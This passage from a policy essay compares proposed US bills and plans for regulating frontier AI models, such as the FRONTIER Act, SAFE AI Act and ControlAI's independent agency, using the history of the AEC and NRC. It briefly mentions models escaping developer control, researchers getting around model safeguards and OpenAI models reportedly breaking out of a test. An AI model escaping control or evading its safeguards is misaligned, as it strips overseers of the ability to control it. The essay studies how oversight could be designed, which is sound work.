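A broad agency can also be wrong about a whole technology, as the AEC was when it estimated how long fallout stayed in the upper atmosphere. The Defense Department could dispute that estimate because it had its own figures. A single AI agency could be responsible for frontier models without being the only agency that understood them. Health, financial and security agencies would need their own experts and access to the evidence, so that someone outside the AI agency could notice when it was wrong.

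## Which functions a frontier AI agency would join or keep apart

Deciding that one agency should oversee frontier models still leaves open which functions it should have. The designs proposed in Washington as of December 2026 divide up six: building or buying AI, promoting the industry, setting safety standards, testing models, licensing or blocking their release, and investigating incidents. The AEC did the nuclear equivalent of all six.

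Some of these jobs are easier to do well together. People who test models learn how they fail, which helps them write standards. Whoever decides whether to release a model should also be able to order another test, which the AEC's regulators could not do after the Idaho cooling tests. But an agency that uses a model, or wants to sell it abroad, has a reason to want it to pass its tests. Investigation is also hard to combine with licensing. The officials who approved a model know it well, but they would have to ask whether they had been wrong. In 1975 Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, independent of the department that contains the Federal Aviation Administration.

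### What Commerce, Energy and the White House already do

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the government. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says its rigorous evaluations earned the trust of companies and officials, but that its funding is precarious and its budget is about a tenth of its British counterpart's. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gave CAISI's appropriation as $15 million.

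When Commerce renamed the centre in June 2025, it also told it to oppose foreign rules that would burden American AI companies. This promotional duty is modest, but the rest of the department has larger ones. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Commerce to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. The department also decides which exports need a licence. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department told Anthropic to get licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. It calls this the first direct use of export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One cabinet secretary therefore already both promotes and restricts American AI exports.

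The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up in November 2025 to build an AI platform for scientific research, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. AI companies are helping to build it. If Congress made the department the main tester of frontier models, the department would often judge products that it used or had helped to develop.

The White House has its own Task Force for Super Intelligence, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

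Mills reports that in June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing and explicitly ruling out compulsory licensing. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release. Officials made this change in six months without a new law from Congress, and they could reverse it just as fast.

### Where each design puts the six jobs

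Three of the designs would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan backed the original FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally joining her. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They also report that none would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

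Two other bills would use the Department of Energy. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a testing programme at the department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The ATOMIC Act, by Maloy and Jacobs, covers only nuclear dangers. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and the campaign group ControlAI has proposed an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce.

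| Design | Standards | Testing | Licensing or blocking | What else the department does with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | The commerce secretary can block a model | Promotes and controls exports |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce sets binding standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model | Promotes and controls exports |
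| MONITOR Act | Commerce sets up the evaluations | Private verifiers | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Promotes and controls exports |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce cannot set any | Private evaluators, whom the companies may pay | A court decides, if Commerce asks it to | Promotes and controls exports |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy recommends them for later | Energy | Testing is compulsory; Energy recommends a licensing system for later | Runs the Genesis Mission |
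| ATOMIC Act | None | Energy's laboratories, for nuclear dangers | None | Runs the Genesis Mission |
| ControlAI's plan | The agency sets them | The agency monitors models with its own experts | The agency grants licences and can shut models down | The agency belongs to no department |

The table omits incidents because the bills mostly just require companies to report them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, those reports go to a Commerce official, and the SAFE AI Act would also require them. But someone still has to work out what happened and tell other companies, which the NRC did badly after the Davis-Besse malfunction. If the official who investigates an incident also approved the model, the findings could embarrass that official.

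The table shows less clearly whether the regulator must consider AI's benefits. Under the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company has reduced the danger enough when a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its "catastrophic risk". This test requires weighing AI's benefits without creating a duty to promote AI, and it partly answers the complaint that safety regulators ignore what society loses by waiting. However, private verifiers would apply the test first, and they would be hired by the company that expects to profit from the benefits.

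The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating how companies develop AI. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI hold companies to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". In their view, this would in effect allow the centre to ban AI research done entirely by AI. It would also let a department with orders to promote American AI exports decide how fast American AI could improve. Jacobs defended the bill by arguing that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The AEC's history suggests that government departments shouldn't police themselves either.

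Anthropic's draft gives the narrowest power to block a model. The risk would have to be imminent and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators'. The draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it alone.

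A court is a defensible choice because no secretary can order a judge to approve a favoured company's model or to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that has been a target of the second kind of pressure. But evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. After safety advocates attacked the draft in October, Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

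The two Energy bills would give that department little power over releases at first. In KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), an aide to Maloy said of the ATOMIC Act, "That's not putting guardrails on it", and left limits on companies for a later discussion. The department would study whether models could help someone build a bomb or could produce "restricted data", the category of nuclear secret that Congress created in 1946. Few people outside the department's laboratories know enough to answer either question.

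Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would also have the Department of Energy draw up a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would use the test results to recommend standards, licensing requirements and "regulatory oversight structures", according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. It makes sense to test first and design the regulator afterwards, but the department builds AI with these companies and would be advising Congress on how strictly to regulate them, and perhaps on whether the department should keep its oversight role. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

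ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is closest to the NRC. The Senate would confirm its commissioners, who would serve staggered terms and come from both parties in nearly equal numbers. Its scope would be much wider than that of the Commerce bills, with three kinds of licence:

- **Training:** for anyone training a model with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act.
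- **Computing:** for data centres that can do more than 10^17 calculations a second.
- **Applications:** for companies that build products on a licensed model, which would have to declare what the products are for.

The computing licence would apply even to small data centres. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, would be enough to reach the limit. A data centre at exactly that limit, running at full speed, would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train the smallest model that needed a training licence. The agency would have authority over the materials, the plants and most of the uses, as the AEC did, but it would not share the AEC's duty to build and promote them.

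Senator Sanders's proposed department would go further still. Barrett reported that it would police the whole industry and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that it has not passed by then.

### A dangerous model that Commerce wants to export

Suppose the Commerce Department has spent a year arranging for a friendly government to buy access to an American company's AI model, and the secretary has announced a date for the signing. A week before that date, testers discover that the model can break into the systems that control electricity grids, with hardly any human help.

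The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a private verifier, which would do the testing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Reports and referrals would also go to state attorneys general who have signed up for them. The company, the verifier, the secretary and perhaps several states would therefore know about the danger.

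With that many people informed, the finding would be hard to hide, but someone could soften it. The 72-hour rule applies only if the verifier decides the danger is present or impending. The verifier depends on the company for its fee and on a Commerce under secretary for its licence, and the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary. However, the verifier can lose its licence if a model it has passed turns out to be unsafe. It has a defence if it identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, which gives it a good reason to report problems in writing.

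Only the secretary can act on the referral. He can suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, and the company can challenge the suspension in court. Trahan's office describes this as the only way a federal official can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If he prefers to sign the export deal, no other department can overrule him on those grounds. Congress gets a report twice a year on how he has used the power and a copy of every order he issues, but if he decides not to act, there is no order to send. The attorneys general could go public, and could seek penalties if the company had broken the Act's rules, but they could not issue a federal order to stop the sale.

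Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the testers are government employees working inside the company. They would probably find the problem earlier, because they test models before the company uses them even internally. Their report goes through the Commerce Department to the same secretary. His appointees could ask for another round of tests after the signing, rewrite the conclusions or move a stubborn tester to another job. The AEC's managers did the last two during the emergency cooling dispute.

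The secretary could block the model, and would have emergency powers to do so almost as soon as the bill became law. If he did not, a state or the company itself might still stop the sale. A state could enforce its own stricter law, since the federal rules would be only a minimum. The company would be liable for unintended harm its model did to outsiders, so its lawyers might pull out of the deal even if the government wanted to go ahead. But the lawyers would be acting on what the company knew, and the public might hear nothing.

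A protected route from the testers to Congress would help. The AEC had to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy informed, although it did not always do so promptly. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make Commerce tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. But Commerce would also set the reporting thresholds, so a frightening test result would reach Congress this way only if Commerce counted it as an incident even when nobody had been hurt.

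In ControlAI's agency, the finding reaches commissioners from both parties. None of them works for the commerce secretary, so he can argue with them but cannot give them orders. A board of experts inside the agency could order the model shut down, and the company might lose its licence. To suppress the finding, people with different political loyalties would have to cooperate, and they would take the blame if it came out later. The president would still choose the chairman, and might be able to dismiss the other commissioners if Sunstein is right about the Supreme Court.

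This design has its own weak point. If the agency and Commerce did not have to share what they knew, the agency might not learn of an export deal, and Commerce could sign it in good faith without knowing about the danger the agency knew of.

Anthropic's draft would do worst in this case. The evaluators would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, but only Commerce, which wants the sale, could go to court. Separating evaluation from promotion does not help much if the promoter decides whether to go to court.

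The case changes again if the government is the customer, as it would be if the Department of Energy wanted the same model for its own laboratories. The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from any "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so as worded the act might not cover the department's own use. This would repeat the exception Congress made for the weapons plants in 1974, for much the same reasons. But a bad model can hurt laboratory staff as easily as a company's customers, and the staff would have fewer outsiders looking after them.

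### What separation would cost

Keeping testers separate from promoters requires staff who understand frontier models, and the government has few of them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay about the July bill, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the under secretary who would run nearly everything. The bill gave the office no budget and no special hiring power, but gave it 180 days to write several sets of rules. It did not mention CAISI, which already had staff and working relationships with the companies. An earlier draft, in June, would have written CAISI into law, given it $100 million a year, and let it pay experts above the normal government scale.

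The essay is not optimistic about CAISI either, which had recently lost people including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but it doubts that starting a second office in the same department would help. That seems right, because the new office would compete with CAISI for the same few experts, and both would still report to the same secretary. The government would take on most of the drawbacks of separation and gain little of the independence.

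Duplication would be most wasteful for nuclear and other secret work. An independent AI agency could not easily build its own team of weapons designers, and it would have little reason to, since the Department of Energy already employs them. It could instead pay for work in the department's laboratories, as the NRC's research office did.

Separation could also slow testers' access to models. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes CAISI as a "voluntary testing ground". Companies can show it an unfinished model without much fear, because it cannot punish them for what it finds. They would be more careful with an agency that could refuse a licence, and might involve lawyers. A legal right of access would solve part of this, and the SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the companies. But Hashim and colleagues complain that most of the bill would take 18 months to take effect, which is a long time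 in AI. And if several agencies each had a right to test, each would need its own secure access to the model, giving thieves more places to attack.

ControlAI admits in a footnote that moving the regulator out of Commerce has "a wide range of costs and benefits". It would accept a regulator in Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. The SI Force may run into this difficulty, because the director of national intelligence now chairs it.

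Gaps between agencies may be the most serious drawback of splitting functions, since they are easy to create by accident. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, reserved that power for the commerce secretary when the danger was imminent and catastrophic. If Congress had passed both as written, a company ordered to shut down a model could have asked a court which department had the authority to do so.

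The bills' thresholds do not match either. The ATOMIC Act would cover a company that had spent $2 billion on AI in five years. The July FRONTIER Act required a verifier only for companies that had spent at least $10 billion in three years and had revenues above $5 billion. A company that spent $3 billion over the past three years would have to let Energy test its model for nuclear dangers, but would not need a licensed verifier to check whether the model could attack a power grid. Hospitals faced a similar split when the AEC regulated their reactor-made cobalt but not their radium. The July bill also let Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them, so as companies learned to train dangerous models more cheaply, Commerce would have needed Congress to bring those companies under the law.
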